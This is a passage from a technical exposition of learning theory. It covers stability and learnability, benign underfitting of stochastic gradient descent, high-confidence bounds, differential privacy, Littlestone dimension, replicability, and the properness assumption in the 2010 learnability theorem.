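It remains to show that A′ is an AERM. Its empirical risk is close to its true risk, its true risk is close to F*, and by the converse lemma F* is close to the lowest empirical risk. These three gaps sum to at most 3·ε_cons(m^(1/4)) + 8B/√m, which completes the proof.

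For a learner with rate 1/√m and B = 1, the AERM rate is about 3m^(−1/8). With m = 10⁸ examples, A′ uses 10,000 of them and has an excess risk of at most 0.01 and a stability rate of 0.0002. But the bound on its excess empirical risk is 0.3, and reducing that bound to 0.03 would take 10¹⁶ examples.

This slow rate comes from the proof, not the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a more direct argument for randomised rules, which the next section covers, and it works here too. The examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected excess empirical risk is the same whether A receives the first √m of them or √m chosen at random from the sample. The resample S′ with k = √m has the same distribution as this random choice, conditional on no position repeating, which has probability at least 1/2. By the second step of the lemma's proof, the expected excess empirical risk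 is then at most 2·ε_cons(√m), which is 0.02 in the example.

Using replacement instead of removal also improves the stability rate. Replacing an example leaves the sample size unchanged, so the stability of A′ follows directly from its definition. In their 2009 conference paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built the stable rule similarly but measured leave-one-out stability, and obtained the rate 6·ε_cons((m − 1)^(1/4)) + 19B/√(m − 1). In the example, this rate is about 0.6, compared with 0.0002 for replacement.

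Villa and colleagues point out that in supervised learning every AERM for a learnable class is stable, whereas in the general setting the theorem guarantees only that a stable AERM exists. They add that its construction is not explicit, and they ask for constructive proofs that would suggest how to design stable rules. A′ is explicit given a learner A, but the proof does not show how to find A.

### Two properties imply the third

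The converse lemma has a further consequence. For a sample S and a rule A, consider four numbers: the lowest empirical risk, the empirical risk of A(S), the true risk of A(S), and F*. Each property of a rule makes two of them close:

| Property | Numbers it brings together |
|---|---|
| A is an AERM | lowest empirical risk, empirical risk of A(S) |
| A generalises | empirical risk of A(S), true risk of A(S) |
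| A is consistent | true risk of A(S), F* |
| The problem is learnable (converse lemma) | F*, lowest empirical risk |

The four gaps form a closed chain, so if three of them tend to zero, the fourth does too. On a learnable problem, any two of the first three properties therefore imply the third, under each distribution separately. In particular, a rule that learns and generalises must be an AERM. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that finding a learning rule may require considering rules that are not ERMs, but never rules that are not AERMs.

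A rule can also have just one of the three properties. A rule that always returns the same hypothesis generalises but is usually neither consistent nor an AERM. ERM on the missing-coordinates problem is an AERM, but it does not generalise and is not consistent. In binary classification with finite VC dimension, every rule generalises, and a rule is consistent exactly when it is an AERM.

One can also use the result to prove that a problem is not learnable, by finding one rule and one distribution for which exactly two of the properties hold. Let H be the set of all finite subsets of the interval [0, 1], and let the loss be 1 if z lies outside h and 0 if it lies inside. Under a continuous distribution every finite set has probability 0, so every hypothesis has risk 1 and every rule is consistent. The rule that returns the sample itself, as a set, has empirical risk 0 and is an ERM. Since its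 true risk is 1, it does not generalise, and the problem is not learnable.

All rules perform equally well under the distribution in this proof. Learners fail under a different one, the uniform distribution D on N points chosen at random from [0, 1]. The set of all N points has risk 0, but a learner that has seen at most m of them cannot guess the rest, so its risk is at least 1 − m/N, or 0.999 when N = 1000m.

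The certificate is useful because non-learnability is harder to prove in the general setting than in binary classification, where it is enough to show that ERM is inconsistent under some distribution. In the general setting, another AERM might still learn the problem, and the certificate rules out all AERMs at once.

### A learner that fits the sample as badly as possible

The theorem characterises which problems are learnable, but not all the rules that learn them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this by reversing the loss in the last example, so that it is 1 if z lies inside h and 0 if it lies outside. The empty set is then the best hypothesis, with risk 0. Their rule returns the empty set if two examples in the sample are equal, and otherwise returns the sample.

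Under a continuous distribution there are almost surely no duplicates, and the rule returns the sample. This hypothesis has empirical risk 1, the highest possible, and true risk 0. So the rule is not an AERM and does not generalise. It isn't stable either, since an example has loss 1 when it is in the sample and loss 0 after another example replaces it.

The rule is nevertheless universally consistent, because a sample without duplicates is likely to have a small total probability. Suppose D is uniform on N points and there are 100 examples:

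- For N = 1,000, the sample contains duplicates with probability 0.99, and the rule returns the empty set.
- For N = 1,000,000, duplicates are unlikely, but the whole sample has a probability of only 0.0001.
- The worst case is near N = 5,000. With probability 0.37 there are no duplicates, and the rule returns a set of probability 0.02. Its expected risk is about 0.007.

For general discrete distributions, the proof uses a result by David McAllester and Robert Schapire about the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the total probability of all unseen instances by the fraction of examples that occur only once in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is of order log(m/δ)/√m. If the sample has no duplicates, the estimate is 1, so nearly all the probability is on instances outside the sample.

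Nobody would use this rule, since always returning the empty set works better and has all three properties. This example would matter more if a standard method learned in the same way.

### Stochastic gradient descent can underfit and still learn

Stochastic gradient descent is such a method. One pass learns every stochastic convex optimisation problem, and the proof does not use the empirical risk of the final output. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed convex problems on which that empirical risk stays above the minimum by a constant. They call this underfitting benign because it does not worsen the true risk.

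The first part of their loss is ‖a * h‖, the missing-coordinates loss with x = 0. Each coordinate is now present with a probability of only 1/(4m²), so the expected value of this part is at most 1/(2m) for every h in the unit ball. Almost any hypothesis is therefore good. The empirical risk can still be large if h moves along coordinates that happen to occur in many of the training examples. In a space of very high dimension there are, for each t, coordinates that are present in all of the first t − 1 examples. The second part of the loss steers SGD along them:

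1. *Recording.* Every coordinate has an extra coordinate attached to it. A tiny linear term in the loss raises the extra coordinate by η/d whenever the original one is present in an example, where η is the step size and d the number of original coordinates.
2. *Choosing.* Another term is the largest sum of a coordinate of h and its extra coordinate. At step t its gradient selects a coordinate that was present in every earlier example and that SGD has not yet used, and SGD moves a distance η along it.
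3. *No correction.* The choice depends only on earlier examples, and each coordinate is rare. The chosen coordinate is therefore most likely absent from example t and from all later examples, and no later gradient moves h back.

After the last step, h differs from 0 by η in about m of the original coordinates. Example s contains all the coordinates that SGD chose after step s, so the loss of h on it is about η√(m − s). Averaged over the m examples, this gives h an empirical risk of about ⅔·η√m, while the origin has empirical risk 0. SGD needs η of order 1/√m for its best rate, and with that step size the excess empirical risk of h is a constant.

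The construction works as planned with probability at least 1/2, since each of the m steps fails with probability at most 1/(2m). In that case, for any average of the last hypotheses, the proof gives an empirical risk of at least η(√m − 1)/40 and a true risk of at most η/√m. For m = 10,000 and η = 0.01, these bounds are 0.025 and 0.0001. (The problem changes with m, but one can merge all of these problems into one by adding to each instance a number that selects the loss.)

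Koren and colleagues' construction needs m^(4m) dimensions, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten examples. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) reduced this to order m². *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) reduced it further to order m·log m, with d = 712·m·log m in the proof. That proof replaces the coordinates with nearly perpendicular vectors, as Feldman did for ERM. With probability at least 1/2, some vector belongs to all of the first m/16 examples and to none of the others. SGD stays at the origin until it has processed those examples, then moves towards that vector. Its excess empirical risk is at least min(η√m, 1)/365. The dimension cannot be much lower, because this kind of underfitting is possible only where uniform convergence fails.

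On these problems, SGD is consistent but is not an AERM and does not generalise. By the swap identity, it lacks even average replace-one stability, the weakest of the replacement conditions. At least for losses with kinks, this contradicts the 2010 suggestion that SGD succeeds because of regularisation and stability. The suggestion is more plausible for smooth convex losses, where earlier work cited by Koren and colleagues shows that one pass of SGD with the usual step size is uniformly stable, with a rate of order 1/√m.

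On convex problems, SGD's empirical risk can be far above its true risk, but on average it can fall below the true risk by at most order 1/√m. This follows from a bound by Koren and colleagues, who prove that on a convex problem with Lipschitz constant L and a domain of diameter R, the expected lowest empirical risk is at most 4LR/√m below F*. Their bound is a convex version of the converse lemma with a much better rate. For the unit ball, L = 1 and m = 10⁸, it gives 0.0008, where the general lemma gives 0.2 for a learner with rate 1/√m. If the losses are convex only on average, as in the examples of Kale and colleagues, SGD can also learn while its empirical risk is a constant below its true risk. By the converse lemma, no rule learns such losses under every distribution at a rate independent of the dimension.

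A small change to SGD restores the other two properties. Koren and colleagues draw m examples from the sample at random, with replacement, and weight earlier hypotheses more heavily in the final average. The excess risk is then at most 10LR/√m, the output nearly minimises the empirical risk, and the empirical and population risks agree up to order 1/√m. But replacing one example can still move the output by order η√m, which is constant in m for the usual step size η. Whether SGD underfits therefore depends on how it goes through the sample, and the examples in *Benign Underfitting* are "path-dependent" in the terminology of *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026).

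### Is stability too easy to obtain?

Subsampling makes any rule stable, even a useless one, so every problem has a rule with uniform replace-one stability. The choice of √m as the subsample size does not matter much. If the rule uses m^(3/4) examples instead, which is a million when m = 10⁸, the stability rate is 0.02, and a learner with rate 1/√n on n examples has an excess risk of 0.001. One could therefore object that stability is too easy to achieve to separate learnable problems from the others.

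The finite-subsets problem with loss 1 outside h is not learnable, so no rule for it is both stable and a near-minimiser of empirical risk, though each condition is easy to satisfy alone. The ERM that returns the whole sample has empirical risk 0 but is unstable. The rule that returns only the first √m examples is stable, but under a continuous distribution its empirical risk is 1 − 1/√m, or 0.99 for 10,000 examples.

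The theorem can also be stated without mentioning stability. A problem is learnable if and only if some rule that uses only the first √m examples comes close to the lowest empirical risk on all m, at one rate for all distributions. Any such rule is stable and therefore learns. Conversely, if the problem is learnable, A′ is such a rule. This condition is close to the definition of learnability itself, with the full sample replacing the unknown distribution. It is also much harder to check than the VC dimension, which can be worked out from H without considering any learning rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is less simple and elegant than a finite dimension, and they ask for a more combinatorial one.

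The objection is right about what the general proof uses, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim more than the existence of A′. They describe stability as "strictly more powerful" than uniform convergence for characterising learnability, and as the core condition that guarantees learnability. The first claim is correct, because the theorem covers problems without uniform convergence and shows that no stable near-minimiser exists for problems that are not learnable. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015), which studies learning rules that protect the privacy of individual examples, calls the result an "important breakthrough in learning theory".

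The convex case supports the second claim better than the general proof does. Regularised ERM uses every example, and the penalty makes it stable. With L = B = 1 and 10⁸ examples, the bound on its average excess risk is about 0.0003. Running the same method on a subsample would raise the bound to 0.03. In convex problems, ERM already attains the empirical minimum and the difficulty is making it stable, whereas in the general proof stability is automatic and the rule has to be kept near the minimum.

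Even in convex problems, stability does not explain every successful method. Vansover-Hager and colleagues found that, with the usual step size of order 1/√m, a second pass of SGD over the same examples can raise the excess risk to a constant. In their construction, the first pass encodes the whole sample in SGD's current hypothesis, and SGD then moves towards a vector that none of the examples contain. From the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk after T steps of size η is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), as long as this is below a constant, and stability gives a matching upper bound. The same stability bounds apply to the first pass but are far too pessimistic there. The first-pass guarantee comes from online-to-batch conversion, which works only while no example has been reused.

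## Randomised rules, high confidence and stronger forms of stability

The rule A′ from the last section runs a learner on the first √m examples, so it is stable only on average over positions. Its empirical risk is also close to the minimum only on average over samples, because the first √m examples of an unluckily ordered sample may be very different from the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues overcome both weaknesses by randomising the rule's choice of hypothesis.

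### Returning a distribution over hypotheses

A randomised rule maps each sample to a probability distribution α over H and then draws a hypothesis from it. Its loss on an instance z is the expected loss

f(α; z) = E_{h∼α}[ f(h; z) ],

which is linear in α. The distributions over H also form a convex set, since a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. Randomisation therefore turns any learning problem, however irregular its loss, into a linear problem over a larger convex set. If the original problem is already convex, a deterministic rule can return the mean of α instead, and by Jensen's inequality its loss is no higher on any instance.

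Let A be a learner with rate ε_cons, and let Ā run A on a subsample of √m examples chosen uniformly at random from the sample.

- *Stability.* A given example is in the random subsample with probability 1/√m. Replacing it changes the expected loss on any instance by at most 2B/√m, whatever the sample and the position.
- *Empirical risk.* On every sample, the expected excess empirical risk of Ā is at most 2·ε_cons(√m). The proof is the resampling argument of the last section, applied to one fixed sample. The order of the examples no longer matters.

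This gives the stronger theorem that a problem is learnable if and only if some rule, possibly randomised, has strongly uniform replace-one stability and comes close to the lowest empirical risk on every sample.

Deterministic rules cannot achieve this, even in the random-bit problem. But suppose a rule picks ten of 100 bits at random and returns their majority. If the 100 bits are evenly split, replacing a 0 with a 1 raises the probability of returning 1 by only about 0.026.

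### A universal learning rule

The stronger theorem leads to a rule that learns every learnable problem, without being given a learner to start from. For sample size m, consider all rules A that ignore the order of the examples and return a distribution over H, and choose one that minimises

sup_S [ F_S(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} F_S(h) ] + sup |f(A(S); z′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)|.

The first term is the worst excess empirical risk on any sample. The second is the worst instability, over all samples, replacements and instances z′. If the problem is learnable with rate ε_cons, then Ā makes both terms small, so the minimiser makes their sum small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound the expected excess risk of the minimiser by

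4·ε_cons(√m) + 8B/√m.

(Their argument in fact gives half of this, because the excess risk of a rule is at most its excess empirical risk plus its instability, which is exactly the sum being minimised.)

In the random-bit problem with 100 examples, one can work out the rule by hand. A rule that ignores order is a list of 101 probabilities of returning 1, one for each possible number of 1s in the sample. In the best list, the probability is 1/2 at fifty 1s, rises by 1/30 with each further 1 and reaches certainty at sixty-five. This rule's worst instability is 0.033 and its worst excess empirical risk is 0.037, so its expected excess risk is at most 0.071 under every distribution.

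For almost any other problem, the search is impossible in practice. If an instance can take 1,000 values, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ samples of 100 examples even when order is ignored, and a rule has to assign a distribution over H to each of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the algorithm completely infeasible but value it for its form. Minimising the first term alone gives ERM, while minimising only the second gives a rule that ignores the data. Minimising their sum is therefore a kind of regularised ERM over learning rules instead of hypotheses, with instability as the penalty.

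### From average guarantees to high confidence

As with regularised ERM, Markov's inequality converts a bound on the average excess risk into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but the new bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ. In binary classification the dependence on 1/δ is only logarithmic.

A general method due to Robert Schapire restores the logarithm. Split the sample into a + 1 equal parts, run the learner separately on a of them, and return whichever of the a hypotheses has the lowest average loss on the remaining part. By Markov's inequality, each run has excess risk above e·ε_cons(m/(a + 1)) with probability at most 1/e. The runs are independent, so all of them fail with probability at most e^(−a). The remaining part serves as a test set for only a hypotheses, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that their average losses on it are accurate. With a = log(2/δ), rounded up, and losses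 between 0 and 1, the excess risk is at most

e·ε_cons(m/(a + 1)) + √( 2(a + 1)·log(4a/δ)/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The published bound lacks the factor a + 1 under the root, although the test part contains only m/(a + 1) examples.)

For a learner with rate 1/√m, 90,000 examples and δ = 0.001, Markov's inequality alone bounds the excess risk by 3.3, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. Splitting the sample into nine parts lowers the bound to about 0.07.

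The method changes the rule, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which some such change is necessary. An instance is a triple (x, y, z), where x is a number between 0 and 1 and y and z are each 1 or −1. There are two kinds of hypotheses:

- The good hypotheses are the constants 1 and −1. The loss of a constant h is y·h.
- Each bad hypothesis has a finite set of k points and a sign s. Its loss is s·z/(2k) if x is one of the k points and 1 otherwise.

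The example allows only distributions in which x is continuous and y and z are fair coin flips, independent of each other and of x. Good hypotheses have risk 0 and bad ones have risk 1. If the values of y in the sample do not sum to zero, one of the constants has a total loss of −1 or less. No bad hypothesis can have a total loss below −1/2, so every ERM returns a good one. If the values of y do sum to zero, both constants have total loss 0. Unless the values of z also sum to zero, a bad hypothesis whose points are exactly the sampled values of x can then have a slightly negative total loss, so every ERM returns a bad hypothesis.

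For even m, this happens with probability of order 1/√m, which is about 0.073 for 100 examples and 0.008 for 10,000. Under these distributions, ERM is consistent and average replace-one stable, both at rate 1/√m. Yet its excess risk is 1 whenever it fails, and a hundred times more data makes failure only about ten times rarer. A logarithmic dependence on 1/δ would require the failure probability to fall exponentially in m.

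The restriction on distributions weakens the example, because the proof establishes ERM's consistency only for the allowed distributions. The problem is trivial for other rules under these distributions, since always returning the constant 1 gives risk 0 with certainty.

### Confidence from uniform stability

Average stability is thus too weak for high confidence, but strongly uniform stability is enough. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and replacing one training example changes the loss on any instance by at most γ. The swap identity then bounds the expected gap between true and empirical risk by γ. Researchers took much longer to determine how large the gap can be on an unlucky sample.

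Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/m. A standard inequality for functions that no single variable can change much then bounds the fluctuations by about γ√m + 1/√m. For regularised ERM with the best choice of λ, γ is of order 1/√m, so this bound does not tend to zero. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) proved a bound nearly linear in γ in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. Their bound also settled the 2010 conjecture about regularised ERM. When λ = log(m)/√m, its excess risk is of order log(m/δ)/√m with probability 1 − δ.

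Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, simplified the proof. They write the gap, up to an error of order γ, as an average of m terms, one for each example. Term i compares the true risk with the loss on zᵢ, for a hypothesis trained with a fresh instance in place of zᵢ. Its mean is zero whatever the other examples are, and replacing any one of them changes it by at most 2γ, so the terms are almost independent. To control the remaining dependence, the proof groups the examples into nested blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each of the log₂ m levels of nesting contributes an error of order γ·log(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the factor log m with a proof that does not use these levels.

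The table omits constants, so its last column is only a rough comparison. It uses m = 10⁸, γ = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.001.

| Bound | Gap between true and empirical risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (γ√m + 1/√m)·√log(1/δ) | 2.6 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | (√γ + 1/√m)·√log(1/δ) | 0.027 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·log(m)·log(m/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | 0.047 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ·log(m)·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | 0.013 |
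| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | 0.001 |

Uniform stability alone cannot improve on the last bound in the table. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructs, for each large m and each γ, a deterministic rule whose gap reaches this bound, up to a constant factor and the cap of 1. The rule does so at all confidence levels down to δ = e^(−cm) for some constant c, but it is artificial and uses exponentially many features. A better guarantee for a particular method must use another property, such as the curvature of the losses.

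These bounds apply to Ā, for which γ is at most 2B/√m. Ā also comes close to the lowest empirical risk on every sample, so if we average its risk over its random choices, it learns with a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ and needs no test set.

### Differential privacy

Strongly uniform stability restricts how much one example can change the expected loss. Differential privacy restricts how much it can change the probability of any set of outputs, so that nobody can tell from the output whether a particular person's data were in the sample. In the rest of this section, ε and δ are privacy parameters. A randomised rule A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all samples S and S′ that differ in one example and every set G of hypotheses,

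P(A(S) ∈ G) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ G) + δ.

Privacy is pure if δ = 0 and approximate otherwise.

An ε-differentially private rule is stable, because replacing one example changes its expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. A stable rule need not be private, however. Regularised ERM is stable but deterministic, so if replacing an example moves its output even slightly, the probability of the new output rises from 0 to 1, which ε-differential privacy rules out for every finite ε.

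In *Learning with Differential Privacy*, Yu-Xiang Wang, Jing Lei and Stephen Fienberg proved a private counterpart of the 2010 theorem. A problem is learnable by a purely private rule if and only if some purely private rule is an AERM with the same rate for all distributions. If a private AERM exists, running it on a random subsample of √m examples lowers its ε to order 1/√m. The resulting rule is stable at a rate that tends to zero, and a stable AERM learns. Conversely, running a private learner on random subsamples gives a private rule with nearly minimal empirical risk on every sample, for the same reason as with Ā.

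Subsampling makes any rule stable, but it does not in general make the rule purely private. It gives (0, 1/√m)-privacy, so every learnable problem would be privately learnable if definitions of private learning let δ fall that slowly. That guarantee would offer little protection, because even a rule that publishes one randomly chosen training example is (0, 1/m)-private, although it always exposes somebody. These definitions therefore require δ to be much smaller than 1/m.

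### Why thresholds are not privately learnable

Thresholds on the line have VC dimension 1, so a few examples are enough to learn them, but no purely private rule can learn them. Choose K disjoint intervals on the line. In the k-th interval, pick a threshold and let Sₖ be a sample of m points from that interval, half on each side of the threshold and labelled by it. Any threshold outside the interval mislabels half of Sₖ. If a rule has expected empirical risk of at most 0.1 on each of these samples, then on Sₖ it returns a threshold in the k-th interval with probability at least 0.8.

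Replacing m examples turns Sₖ into S₁, so given S₁, the rule returns a threshold in the k-th interval with probability at least 0.8·e^(−εm). If there are at least e^(εm) intervals besides the first, these probabilities add up to at least 0.8. The first interval also has probability at least 0.8, so the total would exceed 1, which is impossible. With ε = 0.1 and 100 examples, about 22,000 intervals are enough for this contradiction, and the line can hold any number of them. Therefore no purely private rule is close to the lowest empirical risk on every sample, and by the theorem of Wang, Lei and Fienberg, the problem is not privately learnable.

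This proof covers proper learners and pure privacy. On a finite grid of n points, approximate privacy greatly reduces the number of examples needed. A purely private rule needs a number that grows like log n, while an approximately private rule can learn from 2^O(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. (In base 2, log* of 65,536 is 4.) Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that even improper approximately private learners need at least on the order of log* n examples, so thresholds on an infinite domain are not learnable with approximate privacy either.

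The proof must cover rules that may return any function. By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough grid contains a large subset with the following property. For samples from the subset, the probability that the rule labels a new point 1 is almost exactly determined by how many training points lie below it. For an accurate rule, this probability must go from below 1/3 to above 2/3 along the line, so it jumps by at least order 1/m at one of the m training points. If that training point moves, the jump moves with it, so the point's position can be inferred from the distribution of outputs. Privacy limits the number of positions that can be distinguished this way to about 2^(m²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

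### Littlestone dimension and global stability

Thresholds are the only obstacle. The relevant measure of a class H is its Littlestone dimension, which comes from online learning. It is defined using complete binary trees with an object at each branching point, one branch for the label 0 and the other for 1. H shatters such a tree if every root-to-leaf path agrees with some hypothesis in H. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, or infinite if there is no deepest one. It equals the number of mistakes that the best online learner makes in the worst case when some hypothesis in H is always right.

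If all branching points at the same depth hold the same object, shattering the tree is the same as shattering a set, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension. It can be much larger, as it is for thresholds, which shatter the tree of a binary search. This tree has depth 10 on a grid of 1,023 points and can be arbitrarily deep on the real line. By a theorem of Saharon Shelah, a class of Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the thresholds on about log d points. Alon and colleagues concluded that learning such a class privately takes at least on the order of log* d examples, so a privately learnable class has finite Littlestone dimension.

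Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse for approximate privacy. They introduced global stability: a rule has it, with parameter η > 0, if some hypothesis h satisfies

P_{S∼D^m}( A(S) = h ) ≥ η.

Global stability requires a rule to return the same hypothesis with some fixed probability when the whole sample, rather than one example, is redrawn. To build such a rule for a class of Littlestone dimension d, the construction feeds random examples to an online learner that makes at most d mistakes. If the learner has made all d, it must have found the true labelling, because otherwise one more example would force another mistake. If it usually makes fewer, the construction runs it on two independent samples. If the two outputs often agree, the rule is already globally stable. Otherwise, the construction takes an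 object on which they differ, guesses its label at random, and gives the labelled object to the run whose output contradicts that label. The guess is right half of the time, and that run has then made one more mistake on correctly labelled data.

A globally stable rule can be made private by running it on many separate batches of data and adding a little noise to the count of each output. Each example affects only one batch, so the noise hides its influence, while the frequent hypothesis can still be identified from its high count. For binary classes, online learnability, private learnability and the existence of a globally stable learner are therefore equivalent.

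The first construction needed a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced this to order d·log d for fixed accuracy and privacy. For d = 10, d·log d is about 23, before constants, while 2^(2^d) is above 10³⁰⁰. Some classes have d equal to their VC dimension v and need order d examples even without privacy, so the bound is nearly optimal in terms of d alone. It is still open whether a number of examples polynomial in v and log* d is enough.

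The equivalence does not cover pure privacy, since some classes of Littlestone dimension 2 have no purely private learner. *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* (Jung, Kim and Tewari, 2020) extends the equivalence to multiclass problems, but for regression it proves only that private learnability implies online learnability.

### Replicability

A replicable rule, run on two independent samples with the same internal random bits, returns the same hypothesis with high probability. A majority vote on fair coin flips is not replicable, but it becomes replicable if the random bits set a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 and the rule returns 1 when the fraction of 1s exceeds it. Two samples of 10,000 flips differ in their fraction of 1s by about 0.006 on average, so the cut-off falls between them, making the outputs differ, with probability about 0.03.

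Replicable and approximately private learning are possible for the same classes, so thresholds on the line, which are not privately learnable, are not replicably learnable either. The two kinds of learning can still differ in running time. The first polynomial-time replicable learner for parities (sums of bits modulo 2) under arbitrary distributions appeared only in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). A weaker condition, pointwise replicability, requires only that two runs probably agree on each fixed object. According to *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026), it needs a number of examples linear in the VC dimension in the realisable case, so thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, are easy to learn this way.

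Stability therefore characterises learnability only in its weak forms, which limit changes in the loss. Ā learns thresholds with strongly uniform stability, because replacing one training example hardly changes its expected loss at any point. Privacy, global stability and replicability constrain the hypothesis itself, and thresholds, one of the simplest learnable classes, cannot be learned under them.

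## Where the theorem assumes a proper learner

The 2010 theorem covers only proper learners, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a learning rule as a map from samples into H. They give no argument for this choice, which probably seemed harmless at the time. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, recall that people had traditionally used improper learners to save computing time, and that it seems counterintuitive for a learner with unlimited computing power to gain from using functions outside the class. They then prove that some multiclass problems can be learned only by improper learners.

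Later papers handle the restriction in different ways. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg), which builds on the theorem, states that its results "do not apply to improper learning". *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) uses two definitions of a learning algorithm without comment. In its multiclass theorems, an algorithm may return any function from objects to labels, but when the paper places its results in the General Learning Setting, the algorithm must return a member of H. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) does not cite the 2010 theorem. It lets learners return any function and compares their error with the lowest error in H.

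### Why binary classification hides the restriction

In binary classification, proper and improper learners can learn the same classes. If the VC dimension is finite, every ERM is a proper learner for the class. If it is infinite, the lower bound from the first section applies to any function a learner might return, even one outside the class, because the sample gives no information about the labels of unseen objects.

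Even the sample sizes hardly differ, because the lower bounds that Daniely and colleagues quote hold for learners of any kind and nearly match the upper bounds for the worst ERM.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) gives a direct way to convert an improper learner into a proper one for realisable problems in which the learner chooses which objects to have labelled. The conversion uses a finite set of objects large enough that any two classifiers in H that agree on it disagree elsewhere with probability at most ε. If the improper learner labels all of these objects correctly, some member of H gives them the same labels. Returning that member instead makes the learner proper, with error at most ε.

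Properness doesn't restrict learnability in stochastic convex optimisation either, because regularised ERM and SGD are proper and learn every such problem. For one family of these problems, *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) extends the loss from the unit ball to the whole space so that projecting an improper learner's output back onto the ball gives a proper learner with the same accuracy.

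### Why a larger class is no remedy

Applying the theorem to a larger class H′ that contains everything the learner may return would make the learner proper, but it would also change the benchmark F* to the lowest risk in H′. A learner for H′ also does as well as the best member of H, but H can be learnable when H′ is not. For example, an improper learner for thresholds may return any function from the line to {0, 1}. Thresholds are easy to learn, but no rule learns the class of all these functions, because its VC dimension is infinite.

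The randomised rules of the previous section output a distribution over H, which is not a member of H. Its risk is an average of risks that are all at least F*, so it can't be below F*. Combining the hypotheses' predictions into a single prediction, however, can give a risk below F*. Suppose H contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the true value is a fair coin flip. Both hypotheses have risk 1/2, and so does a random choice between them, but always predicting 1/2 has risk 1/4. The proof of the theorem fails only for outputs like this one, which can have a lower risk than every member of H.

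### Where the proof uses properness

| Step | Needs a proper learner? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swap identity | No | It only exchanges independent draws from D |
| A stable AERM learns | No | It needs only an upper bound on the risk |
| Running a learner on a small part of the sample makes it stable | No | Most examples have no influence, whatever the output is |
| Converse lemma | Yes | The risk must be at least F*, and the empirical risk at least the minimum over H |
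| An AERM with average stability generalises | Yes | The risk must be at least F* |
| The randomised rule Ā nearly minimises the empirical risk on every sample | Yes, as published | The excess empirical risk must not be negative |
| High confidence from Markov's inequality | Yes | The inequality holds only for non-negative quantities |

The converse lemma matters most, because the proof that every learnable problem has a stable AERM depends on it. A learner A satisfies E[F(A(S′)) − F*] ≤ ε_cons(k) on a sample S′ of k examples, but the lemma needs the same bound for the absolute value |F(A(S′)) − F*|. The two bounds are equivalent for a proper learner, because the difference is never negative, but an improper learner's risk may be far below F*. The same problem arises when the proof compares the empirical risk of A(S′) with the minimum over H, so the argument linking F* to the lowest empirical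 risk fails at both steps for an improper learner.

In the example from the section on stability, a rule is right either only on the training objects or only elsewhere, with equal probability. It has perfect average stability but never generalises. If H contains only the classifier that is always wrong, the rule's empirical risk never exceeds the lowest in H. An improper rule can therefore fit the sample at least as well as any classifier in H, be stable on average and still not generalise.

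Running an improper learner on separate parts of the sample and testing the results still raises confidence, but it takes more runs. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the average excess risk is at most 0.05. By Markov's inequality, a proper learner has excess risk above 0.1 with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent runs all fail with probability below 0.001. An improper learner's excess risk can be as low as −1, so one has to add 1 to make it nonnegative before applying the inequality. The failure probability is then at most 1.05/1.1, or about 0.955, and the same confidence takes 149 runs. Defining learnability by average excess risk is therefore still equivalent to defining it by high probability for improper learners.

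### An outside hypothesis that beats the whole class

The converse lemma itself, and not only its proof, fails for improper learners, as a small example shows. Let H be the finite subsets of [0, 1], and let the loss of h on z be 1 if z lies in h and 2 otherwise. This is the finite-subsets problem from the section on the theorem, with 1 added to every loss, so no proper rule learns it. Now allow the learner to return one further hypothesis g, which is not in H and has loss 0 on every instance. The learner can then trivially compete with H by always returning g.

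Under a continuous distribution, every finite set has probability 0, so F* = 2. But the set of sampled points is in H and has empirical risk 1, the lowest possible in H. The lowest empirical risk is therefore 1 below F* at every sample size, even though an improper learner exists.

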